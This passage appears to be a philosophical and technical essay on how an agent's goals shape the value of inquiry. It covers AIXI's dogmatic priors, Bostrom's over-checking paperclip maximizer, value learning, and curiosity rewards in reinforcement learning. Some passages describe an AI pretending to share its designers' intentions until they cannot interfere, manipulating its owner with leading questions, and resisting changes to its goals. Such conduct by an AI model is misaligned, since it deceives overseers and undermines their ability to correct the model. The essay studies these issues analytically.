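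An agent that is not yet certain of a belief has a practical reason to avoid becoming certain without evidence. If it rounded its credence in a high-stakes belief up from 0.95 to 1, it would give up a test with a net value of 8. It can see this loss before rounding but not afterwards, so it should keep a record of which beliefs it has tested.

An agent can be much too confident even if it obeys an epistemic norm that forbids certainty about anything that could turn out to be false. At a price of 1, a test of a high-stakes belief is worth buying only if the agent's credence is below about 0.994, so an agent with a credence of 0.995 would refuse the test even though it is not certain.

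### An ideal learner that never explores

A more extreme example comes from the theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring it reward. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealized agent of this kind that no real computer could run. AIXI gives a prior probability above 0 to every environment that a computer program could simulate. It updates these probabilities on what it observes and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Since it rules out no computable environment in advance, it already obeys a norm against being certain which one it is in.

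Leike and Hutter prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI may nevertheless never explore. For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, they construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives a high probability to an environment where everything goes normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but a single departure brings a reward of 0 forever. While the agent follows the policy, each observation is exactly as probable in this environment as under the ordinary alternatives taken together, so no observation makes the punishment seem less likely.

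Suppose the machine in the bolt factory makes 20 bolts an hour on its present setting but could make up to 100. The agent gives probability 10/11 to the hypothesis that touching the dial will wreck the machine permanently. Even if the machine would otherwise reach its maximum output, the agent expects at most 100/11, or about 9 bolts an hour, from touching the dial. It therefore leaves the dial alone, and another year at 20 bolts an hour gives it no reason to reconsider. It would touch the dial only if it expected less than about 9 bolts an hour from leaving it alone. In Leike and Hutter's proof, the prior can be dogmatic enough to make this threshold as low as one likes.

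In one example, the agent's task is to predict a series of zeros and ones, and the dogmatic policy gets every third digit right. AIXI would follow this policy and do worse than random guessing. Yet it learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly. Its errors are about what would happen if it did something else, which it never finds out.

Leike and Hutter say that a dogmatic prior can have the same effect on Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, not only AIXI, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to more cases. There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward is not deterred by lasting punishment. A sufficiently far-sighted agent will learn to act optimally in a standard kind of environment where no mistake is permanent, if it knows it is in one.

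### The danger of trying everything

Leike and Hutter suggest adding a separate drive to explore, and researchers have designed several agents with one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent repeatedly picks an environment at random according to its current credences and acts for a while as if it were in that one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Given limits on how far ahead it plans, Inq is *strongly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any computable environment it will eventually act as well as possible from wherever it has ended up.

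Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that an agent with this guarantee must try, infinitely often, everything that remains available to it. Suppose the agent has tried some action many times without benefit. In some computable environment that has looked the same as the real one so far, trying the action once more would bring the highest possible reward forever. Because the agent is guaranteed to do well in every computable environment, it can't ignore this one, so it has to try again. The same argument applies after each failure.

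If some of the things an agent tries could destroy it, one of them eventually will. With a 1% risk each time, it has a 99% chance of being destroyed within about 460 attempts. It escapes only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues count that as incapacity for an advanced agent in the real world. Their proof assumes that the agent cannot get near-maximal rewards forever, but they say that all existing agents of this kind end up destroyed or incapacitated even without that assumption. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He did not jump, though it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

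They also defend AIXI's tendency to stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. With prior probability 0.5, a second action never gives any reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 at every step after that. At first, a Bayesian agent should try the second action, because one early attempt raises its expected average reward from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt is no longer worth the lost reward. Given its credences, the agent is then right to stop trying for good, even though it is not certain that the action will never give a reward and might be missing twice the reward it gets now.

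### Whether a norm against certainty is the remedy

A norm against certainty would not correct the dogmatic agent, because the agent already obeys it. A requirement to maximize accuracy would give the agent a motive to touch the dial, since its credence of 10/11 leaves an expected squared error of about 0.08. But by its own estimate, it would have to give up at least 11 bolts an hour forever. The same requirement would also give a rightly cautious agent a motive to try things that really would destroy it.

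The prior gives the punishing environment too much weight, so the remedy would need to be a norm about priors that does more than rule out 0 and 1. Occam's razor isn't enough by itself, even though the punishing environment looks contrived. AIXI's prior can already favour simple environments, meaning those that a short program can simulate, but the length of the program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter get their bad priors by choosing an unnatural language. They report that Markus Müller's attempt to define a natural one failed, and they have no replacement.

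The remedy can also come from outside the agent, rather than from an epistemic norm it follows. A designer who wants bolts has a practical reason to give the agent a less pessimistic prior, and other people can provide the missing evidence. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which does not explore on its own but sometimes lets a mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that it asks for help less and less. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and the agents that explore for themselves. A mentor who turned the dial safely would show the bolt agent that its pessimism was unfounded. This works only if the agent has a mentor who can be trusted not to do anything disastrous.

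These remedies come from outside the agent's own calculation of what is worth testing. The agent can't use that calculation to tell a dogmatic fear of the dial from a sensible fear of the high-voltage cable beside it. It has never touched either, expects disaster if it does, and will gather no evidence of its own by staying away. If only its fear of the cable is reasonable, that must be because of what supports each fear, such as what the agent knows about electricity or what has happened to others.

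## How the content of a terminal goal shapes inquiry

So far the bolt agent has always had a use for more bolts, has known what counts as a sound one, and has expected to go on wanting them. Other agents might have goals they can finish, only partly understand, or expect to lose. Each of these differences changes what an agent has reason to find out.

### An agent that has finished its task

A goal with a limit may not call for less inquiry than a goal without one. Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that an agent that wants exactly one million paperclips might never stop working, even after it has made and counted them. The philosopher John Danaher quotes the passage in a commentary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. Bostrom says that a sensible Bayesian agent would never give a probability of exactly zero to the hypothesis that it has not yet achieved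 its goal, because its evidence of success comes from perceptions that could be wrong. If further effort would make failure less likely, and the agent wants nothing else, further effort always has a higher expected utility than stopping.

Suppose an outcome with exactly one million paperclips is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. When the agent finishes, its credence that it has failed is 0.01. Each check finds and fixes 90% of the remaining failures.

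| Check | Chance of failure before | Chance of failure after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 |
| 4 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000009 |

If there is no penalty for checking, the agent never stops, although all the checks together can't gain it more than 0.01. If each check carries a penalty of one millionth of a unit, the agent stops after four, because the fifth would gain it less than the penalty. Even if the penalty were a trillionth of a unit, it would stop after ten.

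The argument therefore depends on checks sacrificing nothing the agent values, or on the sacrifice shrinking as fast as the checks' usefulness does. This is more plausible than it may seem, because a sacrifice counts only if it lowers the agent's own utility. An agent that cares only about its million paperclips could use up a planet on a check and lose nothing it values. Bostrom imagines it building a huge computer to clarify its thinking, in case it has failed in some obscure way. An agent that doubts its own memory may need something like this, since counting again with the same memory would not help much.

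Small changes to the goal greatly change how much the agent needs to know. If it wanted *at least* a million paperclips, it could make some spare ones instead of counting, as it does in the passage Danaher quotes. If it wanted exactly a million, spare ones would make it miss its goal. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have little reason to count them, because it would keep making them whatever the total. Checking is also useful only while the agent can still fix a failure. If the paperclips had left the factory for good, counting them would not change what the agent did.

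Epistemic norms would not restrain this agent. Bostrom's argument even relies on one, the norm against being certain of anything that could turn out to be false. If the agent broke that norm and rounded its credence in success up to 1, it would stop checking. A norm of accuracy would also favour every check that had no downside.

### Ways to make it stop

One forum post calls this the *over-verification problem* and argues that people don't behave like Bostrom's agent partly because they have many aims, so endless checking on one would take resources from the others. But several goals of the same kind are not enough. In the post's example, an agent wants a particular suit, bag and watch. Once it has all three, it has no better use for the Earth's resources than making sure that none of them is fake. To leave the planet intact, the agent would need an aim that conflicts with using it up, such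 as preserving biodiversity. Wanting as many bolts as possible would give it a reason to check less, but it would then want the planet's resources for bolts.

Designers could instead set a probability of success that is good enough. With a threshold of 95%, the agent in the example would not check at all, since it starts at 99%. With a threshold of 99.99%, it would stop after two checks. Danaher reports Bostrom's reply that the agent might not reach 95% in a way humans would find intuitive. That seems right, since the agent would be indifferent between a sensible plan and a disastrous one if both were likely enough to succeed. But this is a separate problem, and the threshold does end the checking.

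*Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, suggests short time horizons, goals that require few resources and aversion to risk. In the comments, one reader proposed capping the agent's energy use. Another pointed out that people usually settle for an answer that is good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon observed. A third agreed and added that nobody would pay the electricity bill of a machine that never finished optimizing.

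The forum post recommends goals that are limited in time as well as quantity. It discusses Gallow's example, in *Instrumental Divergence*, of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow points out that this agent would be irrational to hoard resources or improve its own mind, because that would delay the milk. The post replies that the agent would deliver the milk first and might then convert the Earth into computing hardware to confirm the delivery.

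Both points are correct, because they concern different times. Before the delivery, any side project delays the milk. Afterwards, the agent has nothing else to do. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the delivery failed, and late milk is worth half as much as prompt milk. A check that uses no resources and finds and fixes 90% of failures is then worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0045 of the value of prompt milk. If the order was for milk within ten minutes, though, a later check would be worth nothing, because the agent could no longer fix a failure.

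However, Bostrom's reasoning applies to clocks as well as paperclips. An agent that never gives zero probability to an empirical hypothesis cannot be certain that the ten minutes are over. If it thinks there is one chance in a million that its clock is fast, another check is still worth about a millionth of what it was worth before. A deadline therefore makes the agent stop checking only if each check has some downside, though a tiny one is enough. If each check lost the agent a millionth of a unit, it would stop when its clock showed that the time was up.

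The post also defends repeating goals, such as making exactly ten million paperclips every year. An agent that took over the planet to check this year's total might cause a natural disaster or provoke people to fight back, and so lose next year's production. Suppose it has 100 years left, each worth 1, and a very thorough check carries a one-in-a-million risk of ruining them all. Each check then has an expected loss of 0.0001, and the agent in the table would stop after two checks. This remedy weakens as the series nears its end and as the agent becomes powerful enough to ignore resistance.

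### A goal the agent has to interpret

Another reader of *Superintelligence 12* wanted to tell the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without disturbing the world. The reader argued that an agent that couldn't understand the second part could not be expected to understand "make ten paperclips" either. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) doubts that anyone could spell out even the first part in advance. He asks whether staples count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody will ever use because all the paper has been turned into clips.

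An agent with an unclear goal can also investigate what the goal means. Suppose the factory's owner orders "durable" bolts. The bolt agent has a credence of 0.6 that he meant load-bearing bolts and 0.4 that he meant rust-resistant ones. It has time to make only one kind. The right kind is worth 100 and the wrong kind nothing. If it guesses, it will make the load-bearing bolts and expect 60. If it phones the owner first, it will get 100 either way, so the call is worth 40.

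What the owner meant is a fact about the world, and the agent can value information about it the same way it values a test of steel. If it were 90% sure of his meaning, calling him would be worth 10. If it could instead make a compromise bolt worth 70 on either reading, it would expect 70 without calling, and the call would be worth 30.

The call has this value only because the agent's goal is to make what the owner meant. If its designers had given it the goal of making load-bearing bolts, finding out that he wanted rustproof ones would not help it. Bostrom makes this point about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It may understand that its designers would be appalled by its methods, but it cares what they meant only as a means to its goal. It might study their intentions so that it can pretend to share them until they can no longer interfere. Such an agent could ask the same questions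 as a helpful one and want the answers just as much.

People can also be unsure of their own values and have no one to ask. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends decision theory to this case. In its model, an agent divides one of its options into more specific versions and considers how much it values each. In one example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. At first, each thinks only of sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes that she mainly wants the seeds, while the baker mainly wants the rind.

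Suppose the arborist could take half of an orange by herself, and values this at 50. She hasn't thought about which part to take and would be equally likely to take either. She expects that on reflection she would value one part at 80 and the other at 20, but she doesn't yet know which. If she reflects first, she should expect 80, so reflection is worth 30.

London and Mohseni prove that free reflection of this kind always has positive expected value if the agent does not expect its average valuation of the option to rise or fall, and thinks the more specific versions might differ in value. This is stronger than Good's theorem, which shows only that free information will not lower expected utility. Reflection gives the agent a new choice between versions of its best option, and the better of two unequal versions is always above their average. If successive rounds of reflection would gain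 the arborist 30, 12, 5 and 2, and each cost her 4, she should stop after three. The paperclip counter follows the same rule when checks use resources.

In Osborne's game, learning the state of the world left player 2 worse off. London and Mohseni show that refining one's options can still bring gains when the players first see one's gain as the other's loss. If either player refines an option, the best combined payoff they can expect in equilibrium rises, provided they think their interests in the finer options may not be exactly opposed. The arborist and the baker can then both have what they want. The result does not apply to chess, where the rules guarantee that one side wins only if the other loses.

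The theorem strongly supports thinking about what one wants before acting, but it has less bearing on changing one's goals. London and Mohseni describe the process as specifying commitments the agent already endorses. The theorem gives the arborist no additional reason to find out whether she ought to care about oranges.

### Steering the answer

An agent that learns its values from other people may also be able to influence what they tell it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, lists some ways to do this, such as asking leading questions, choosing a moment when people are tired, and taking over the channel through which the answers arrive. He studies an agent that is unsure which utility function is correct, and weights each one by its probability of being correct. Its expected utility for an action a is

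Σ_w C(w | a) Σ_u R(u | w) u(w)

where C(w | a) is its credence that w will be the state of the world if it does a, and R(u | w) is the probability that u is the correct utility function if w is the actual state.

His main example borrows its name, "Cake or Death", from a comedy routine by Eddie Izzard. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes and that it should value deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. The result depends on which values the agent uses to judge what it will do after asking:

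| | Asks | Doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| It judges its later acts by its present, mixed values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It judges its later acts by the values it will then have | 2 | 1.5 |
| As in the second row, but it knows the answer will be "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

In the first row, the agent refuses to ask because half the time it would then bake a cake, which its present values rate at only 0.5. Armstrong considers this a simple error that is easy to make in more complicated designs. His formula avoids it by using the probabilities that go with each state of the world, including states where the agent has heard the answer.

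The third row shows a subtler failure. The agent can foresee that the answer will be "cake", yet it stays evenly divided between cake and death unless it hears the answer, so it avoids asking and causes three deaths. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would scheme to get the same answer. Armstrong's solution, "conservation of expected ethics", requires that whatever the agent does, it must expect its probability for each utility function to stay the same on average. An agent that knew what it would hear would then already have changed its mind, so it would gain nothing by not asking. Skyrms set a similar condition for factual learning, and Ulysses hearing the sirens' song did not meet it.

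Even this is not quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easy option or one of the hard one, and will learn before acting whether cake or death is the easy one. It expects to make three of something it half values, for a utility of 1.5. If it heard a reliable source say that the right option is the hard one, its values would still be evenly divided between cake and death on average, but it would make only one of whichever was right, for a utility of 1, so it would rather not hear this. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay the same conditional on any fact, such as "cake is easy". He admits that it is unclear how to build such an agent and that the requirement may be too strong to be useful.

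The bolt agent shows why the exact content of the goal matters. Suppose it can earn the full 100 if load-bearing bolts are right, but only 20 if rustproof bolts are right, because it has poor coatings. Asking the owner an honest question gives it an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. A leading question would get the answer "load-bearing" whatever he had meant. If the agent's goal is to make the bolts he had in mind, it learns nothing from the leading question and its expected utility is only 60, so it has a reason to inquire honestly. If its goal is to make whatever bolts he says he wants, the leading question gives it 100, so it has a reason to manipulate him.

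Designers who choose the first goal face a difficulty, because the owner may never have thought about rust. In that case there is no fact about what he had in mind, and in answering he partly creates the preference he reports.

Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, it receives a constant adjustment that makes up for the expected difference, so it gains nothing by hastening or preventing the change. It acts purely on u before the change and purely on v afterwards. But this agent would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and might not bother to preserve the machinery that updates its values. It also wouldn't try to find out what its values should be. Armstrong thinks designers may want to add a preference for learning values, at least early on. That preference would make the agent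 no longer indifferent, and it might then avoid people likely to make it unlearn something.

### An agent that expects its goals to change

The LessWrong post *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes an agent that wants to produce cups and knows that on New Year's Eve its terminal goal will change to producing paperclips. Its only available action is to start a paperclip factory. According to the post, an intelligent agent would start the factory now.

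The strongest form of the argument appeals to foresight. Intelligence means choosing actions that lead to good outcomes, but no agent can rule out that its goals will change before those outcomes arrive. An agent that knows of this risk and ignores it seems less intelligent than one that allows for it. Since an agent can't tell which goals it will have, it should look for an objective goal, one that is right for every agent, or else prepare for every goal by gaining knowledge and power. People often reason a little like this, as when a teenager with no interest in pensions sees a reason to save. If the argument works, every intelligent agent has a reason to learn about almost everything, whatever it wants now.

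Commenters answered that an agent evaluates the future by its current goals. Before New Year's Eve it does not want paperclips, so wanting them later gives it no reason to make any now. One commenter suggested describing the agent as having a single, unchanging goal of "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips", which would lead it to prepare the factory in advance. Another thought the agent might regard itself as two agents and use up everything that could help the later paperclip-maker, to make more cups before the change.

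What an agent should learn depends on whether its goal is to fill its owner's orders or to make a particular product. Suppose the owner of a bolt factory may switch to making nuts next year, with probability 0.5, and the agent loses 5 units of value now if it takes a course on nuts. If its goal is to fill the owner's orders, whatever they are, the course would gain it 30 units after a switch, so the net value is 0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10. If its goal is to make bolts, the net value is −5, even if the agent is certain that someone will reprogram it to want nuts. A teenager saving for a pension is like the first agent if they already care, at least a little, about the old person they will become.

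In a similar exchange, a supporter of the argument pointed to a newly built paperclip maximizer that does not yet know what a paperclip is. If it went only by its present values, it might destroy a few paperclip factories before it learned what they were for. The critic agreed that this agent should be careful, but on the grounds that its knowledge of the means will improve while its goal stays the same. Expecting to learn that factories are useful is different from expecting to want fewer paperclips. An agent that expected to want fewer paperclips would have a reason to prevent that change, or to build a successor that still wanted them.

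*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, casts some doubt on the critic's last step. It argues that an agent which abandons its goal is not instrumentally irrational. While the agent has the goal, it can take every means required at the time, and once it has dropped the goal, it needs none. A critic of the paper replied on LessWrong with a version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. This critic holds that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is giving up something necessary for it. The reply seems persuasive if Marian's goal is that the wall should end up blue, but less so if she only wants to paint for as long as she feels like it.

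Southan and colleagues hold that an agent may give up its goal. Even if they are right, this does not imply that the agent must prepare for its next goal, so their conclusion does not support *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*.

An agent could be built to judge each outcome by whatever goal it has at the time, as the argument recommends. In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem*, one commenter pointed out that such an agent would want to switch at once to goals that are very easy to achieve. It could decide to want exactly the world it already had. It would then need less knowledge than almost any other agent, so the proposal undermines the broad inquiry it was supposed to justify.

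An agent also cannot prepare for every possible goal by doing what suits them all. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. A new paperclip factory would help an agent that came to want paperclips and hinder one that came to want as few as possible. To prepare sensibly, the agent needs to know which goals it is likely to have and how much it cares now about satisfying them.

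Gallow partly accepts that different goals favour similar means. He argues that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's desires and treats them as a random draw should expect the agent to lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. This is a reason for the observer to expect those choices, and the agent itself may know exactly what it wants. Gallow finds no general lean towards gathering resources or improving one's own mind. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a thesis strong enough to show that artificial agents will seek power.

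Petersen argues more carefully for something like an objective goal. He begins with what he calls *Hume's dilemma*. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Yet people seem to improve their goals, as when Dickens's Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money. Petersen suggests that an agent can make a vague goal more specific by looking for coherence among its aims and beliefs, and that coherence is too formal a standard to count as a goal itself.

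He then argues that this search would lead the agent to consider goals beyond its own. An artificial agent that can copy or rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its own goals and those of its successors. By the same reasoning, there is no sharp boundary between its goals and its designers' goals, or between its designers' goals and everyone else's. A paperclip maximizer that sought coherence with its designers' goals would move towards maximizing useful paperclips, and an agent that sought coherence among everyone's goals would be reasoning ethically.

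The first half of this argument is much stronger than the second. An agent with a vague goal has a good reason to study what its designers wanted, as the bolt agent has a reason to phone the owner. But coherence can only rule out conflicting goals, such as making a paperclip both longer and shorter than 20 nanometres. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who coherently aims to maximize suffering. An agent could know exactly how its goals descended from other people's goals and still give those people's goals no weight.

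Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He grants that the argument might not apply to an agent whose goal needs no interpretation, such as making as many clips as possible of an exact alloy, shape and size. So the claim that an intelligent agent must search for an objective goal holds only for agents whose present goals already refer to one or are vague enough to leave room for one. An epistemic norm might require the clip-maker to investigate whether an objective goal exists, but if it found one, it would change its beliefs and keep making clips.

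## Do capable agents need built-in curiosity?

An agent that could always work out how much a piece of information would help it achieve its goal would not need built-in curiosity, meaning a reward or terminal preference for learning itself, whatever its use. Real agents estimate this badly because they cannot plan very far ahead and their models of the world are incomplete. A designer who only wants an agent to make bolts might therefore get more bolts by making it curious.

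Researchers in reinforcement learning, where the designer decides what earns an agent reward, have tested this idea. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) point out in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers usually reward the agent for exactly what they want, and seldom ask whether they should.

### Choosing rewards by their results

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues described a way to answer that question. The designer first picks a measure of success, called fitness by analogy with evolution. The designer then lists possible reward functions, lets an agent live a lifetime under each one in many environments, and keeps the one whose agents achieve the highest average fitness. The list includes a reward for fitness itself, so the chosen reward function can't do worse than rewarding fitness directly.

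In their first experiment, an agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the very next step, before the food escaped. Fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent's fitness could not increase during that time.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version rewarded the agent for eating, but it also penalized a hungry agent less when a box came open (0.01) than at other times (0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, and had already learned the way to them when the food arrived. It then ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone mostly waited beside one box for it to close.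 Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

The second experiment had a more striking result. An agent searched for a worm that was always at the end of one of three corridors. After the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could not see a worm until it was on the same square, and it planned as though its present observation told it everything relevant, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. Singh and colleagues added a bonus for doing things the agent had not done lately:

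bonus = 1 − 1/c

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The bonus is 0 for an action it has just taken and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps ago.

A designer who wanted only to maximize the number of worms eaten did best by giving the bonus more weight than eating. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, an agent that moved at random ate about 61 worms on average. An agent rewarded only for eating ate about one, because it usually got stuck. An agent with the best mixture of the two rewards ate about 409. That mixture gave eating a weight of 0.147 and the bonus a weight of 0.989, so the agent received about six times as much reward for repeating an action after ten steps as for eating a worm.

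However, the bonus rewards variety rather than knowledge, and the agent's model of where worms appear was still very inaccurate at the end of its life. This is good evidence that a limited agent can benefit from a built-in drive to explore, but weaker evidence that it benefits from wanting accurate beliefs.

Sorg and colleagues ran the worm search for longer and compared the agent with one that could remember which corridors it had checked. They also built a "dark room" in the middle of another grid, where the agent's sensors could not distinguish two neighbouring squares. The figures are worms eaten per 10,000 steps:

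| Agent | Hidden worms | Dark room |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 | 44 |
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 | 138 |
| Best reward found | 745 | 895 |
| Close to the best possible | 1,153 | 903 |

In the dark room, the agent rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. More experience could not correct the model. The best reward had a large penalty for being where the model made errors, with a weight of −0.963, and a small bonus of 0.047 for actions the agent had rarely tried. With this reward, the agent went around the room instead of through it. So the experiments do not support curiosity about everything an agent fails to understand, since this agent did better by avoiding a place it could not learn to predict.

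A reward chosen for one environment also worked in another. Sorg and colleagues tested the dark-room reward in a grid where a giant fan blew the agent away from the food. The agent ate 782 worms per 10,000 steps, compared with 806 under a reward chosen for that grid and 335 under a reward only for eating.

### How the benefit depends on the agent's limits

In a further experiment the agent could see the worm, and Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead it could plan. Reaching food never took more than eight steps. An agent that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward, so the bonus did not help. An agent that could plan eight steps ahead behaved perfectly when rewarded only for eating, so no other reward could improve on that. The bonus helped agents in between a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning did.

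Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds generally, and that an agent without limits would gain nothing from goals different from its designer's. Singh and colleagues cite a similar argument that the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels make about evolution. They argue that a creature that fully understood the world would leave the most descendants if it wanted only descendants, but that one without this understanding does better if it also wants food and sex.

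On this account, the designer builds in curiosity as a means to another goal, but the agent seeks information for its own sake. Singh and colleagues think curiosity differs from other drives only in degree, because eating is also just a step towards reproductive success, though a more direct one than play. Someone who holds that goals set the value of information can accept all of this. The designer's goal explains why the agent has the drive, and the agent's own goals, which now include the drive, determine what it will give up to get information.

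These are tiny artificial worlds, and the method requires a designer who can measure success over many lifetimes before choosing a reward. The results show that built-in curiosity can help, but not that a more complicated agent needs it. Later researchers mostly skipped the search for a reward and wrote a curiosity reward by hand.

### Rewarding surprise

The most common handwritten reward grows with the error in an agent's predictions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it in 54 simulated environments, most of them old Atari games. At each step, the agent's software condenses the image on the screen into a short list of numbers, and a second program predicts what that list will be after the agent's next action. The reward is the squared error between the predicted list and the actual one. The second program also learns from its errors,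 so the same event brings less reward next time and the agent has to find something new.

Suppose the bolt agent finds a lever that always turns on a lamp. It begins with a credence of 0.5 that the lamp will light, and it earns 0.25 for its first pull. If it updates like the agent that began by thinking every long-run proportion equally likely, it earns 0.11 for the second pull and 0.01 for the ninth. By then almost any unfamiliar lever is more attractive.

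Burda and colleagues rewarded most of their agents only for curiosity. These agents never received the game's score or a signal that a game had ended. Agents with one version of the curiosity reward still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. An agent trained with more computing power discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. In Breakout, where a player knocks out bricks with a ball, the remaining bricks form more complicated patterns as the game goes on, so a curious agent has a reason to keep playing well. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they already knew. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

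These successes may be partly due to how the games were designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out a game so that a player who seeks novelty will also make progress. No one lays out a factory so that a curious agent will make useful discoveries. Even in some games, such as Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play.

A better test of the claim about designers' goals combined curiosity with a task. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms and was rewarded only on reaching the last. With curiosity, it usually learned to get there every time, whereas without curiosity it never got there in any trial and so had no success to learn from. By the value-of-information formula, exploring this maze would also have been worthwhile, but only if the agent could already represent the possibility of a reward in a room it had never seen.

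### The noisy television

A second lever in the factory might light its lamp at random on half of all pulls. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 every time. After one pull of the reliable lever, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors would prefer the random lever and keep pulling it forever without learning anything.

Burda and colleagues built this problem into their maze by adding a television and an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal if the experiment ran long enough. They point out that an agent will be drawn in the same way to anything its prediction program is too crude to learn, even if it isn't truly random. In the dark-room experiment, such an agent would have been drawn to the room that the best reward taught the agent to avoid.

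Researchers had known about the problem for decades. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. He first rewarded prediction errors directly and then, in the same year, rewarded *reductions* in error over time. Under the second method, the agent gets a reward of 0.14 for its first improvement in predicting the reliable lever and less after that, while it soon gets almost no reward for the random lever. Others tried to make the agent ignore whatever it could not affect, but this fails if the television has a remote control, because the agent can then change what is on the screen.

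*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares Schmidhuber's two rewards using agents that explore a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells show a fresh pattern of 200 random bits at every visit, and the other half are predictable. After 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs, an agent with the first reward had an error of 7.11 on the predictable cells. This is about the same as the 7.07 that no amount of training could remove on the random cells, so the agent had learned almost nothing about the predictable ones. With the second reward, the error was 2.94. The paper also proposes a further reward based on cumulative improvement, so researchers were still working on the noisy-television problem 35 years later.

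*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains the failure in terms that fit the goals view. It interprets a curiosity reward as a rough estimate of the value of information. Prediction error is a reasonable sign that there is something to learn only if the error will shrink with experience. The paper proposes rewarding the agent for *changes* in its prediction error between moments. If the error is 2 in front of the television and 0.5 elsewhere, the agent receives 1.5 for turning towards the screen, nothing for watching, and −1.5 for turning away. Ignoring any discount for delay, these rewards sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing from the television.

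Rewards that cancel out like this can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best in the long run. Singh and colleagues regard that as a limitation. Their worm-seeking agent could not follow the best plan however long it learned, so it needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently. A designer has to choose between a drive that is safe because its effect fades and one that keeps making up for the agent's limits but may also keep distracting it.

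### Agents that want only information

An agent could also have learning as its only terminal goal. Orseau's 2011 paper *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* describes one as an alternative to AIXI, the ideal learner that may never explore. Orseau's agent aims to explore its whole world optimally, and it needs no teacher to provide rewards.

His first versions valued observations they had considered improbable. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain why that works only in a world without chance. There, an agent can be surprised only if it did not know which world it was in, so every surprise teaches it something. In a world with chance, a surprise may come from noise. A later version, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, developed, is rewarded by the fall in the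 entropy of its credences about which world it is in:

reward = entropy before the observation − entropy after it

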